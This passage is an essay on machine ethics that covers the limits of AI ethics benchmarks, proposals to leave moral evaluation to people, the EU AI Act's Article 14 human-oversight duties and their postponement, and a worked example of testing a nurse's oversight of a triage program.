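Before delegating a moral decision to a machine, a hospital would want evidence that the machine makes such decisions well. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no benchmark can provide it. A benchmark compares a system's answers with the correct ones. Nearly everyone agrees on the correct label for a photograph of a cat, but philosophers disagree about the correct answer to a moral dilemma and about whether there is one at all. If researchers treat majority opinion as the correct answer, they measure agreement with the majority. LaCroix and Luccioni would rather talk about values than ethics, because people then have to say whose values they mean.

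*What machines shouldn't do* (2025) takes a similar argument further, claiming that machines should not produce evaluations at all, partly because nobody can say how well they do it.

Both arguments are good reasons to distrust a single score for how ethical a system is, but they don't rule out every moral test. Formosa and Ryan note that killing people purely for fun is wrong on all plausible theories, so a model that approved of it would be wrong whichever theory is true. Researchers can also check whether a model changes its verdict when only the wording changes, or whether its conclusion follows from the principle it cites. Failing such tests is a good reason not to let a machine decide, though passing them wouldn't prove that it is fit to. The tests are most useful as a filter before any delegation beyond fixed limits, and should be strictest for decisions that no one will review.

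### Leaving the moral choices to people

The alternative is for designers, legislators and accountable officials to make the moral choices while machines supply facts and carry out instructions. Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, proposes that machines should be allowed to describe but not evaluate. For example, a security camera's software could label a man "solitary" and "loitering", which someone can check, but not "suspicious", which also implies that something is bad about him. A guard would have to draw that conclusion and answer for it.

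This would prevent some abuses, such as a system learning to treat a person's race as suspicious while the label conceals it. But the boundary is unclear, because somebody has to decide how many minutes of standing count as loitering, and that the software should report loitering but not, say, that the man is holding flowers. Descriptive output can also be unfair, as it was with the hospital program, which only forecast costs.

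Designers and officials are not automatically accountable either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, large AI companies typically had some kind of ethics or safety committee, but dismantled most of them in the 2020s. Legislators at least have to publish their rules and face elections. Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics is one such rule, though engineers still have to translate it into code and test whether the car complies with it.

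### What human oversight requires

The European Union's AI Act contains a detailed requirement for human oversight. Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether Moor's four kinds of ethical agent are still useful to regulators under this law. The Act sorts systems mainly by their use, so a program for triaging emergency patients counts as high-risk whether or not it represents any ethical principle.

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

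As of October 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most high-risk duties, including the one in Article 14, were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices.

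Complying with a requirement for human oversight will take some of the work of computational ethics. A nurse who oversees a triage program can't interpret a score of 0.8 correctly unless the designers have stated what it measures, such as the risk of death within a day or the expected benefit of treatment. She also needs to know which rule the ranking should follow to tell a mistake from a result she merely dislikes. If the program refers only some cases to her, someone has to define which ones.

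The hospital can then test whether her oversight works. Suppose it takes 50 old cases, changes the program's rankings so that each breaks the hospital's rule, and mixes them into a training session. If she corrects 10, her review catches about 20 per cent of such errors, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 11 to 33 per cent. The hospital would have to give her more time, better information or fewer cases before it could count her as a safeguard. To run the test, it must first write down what a fair ranking is.
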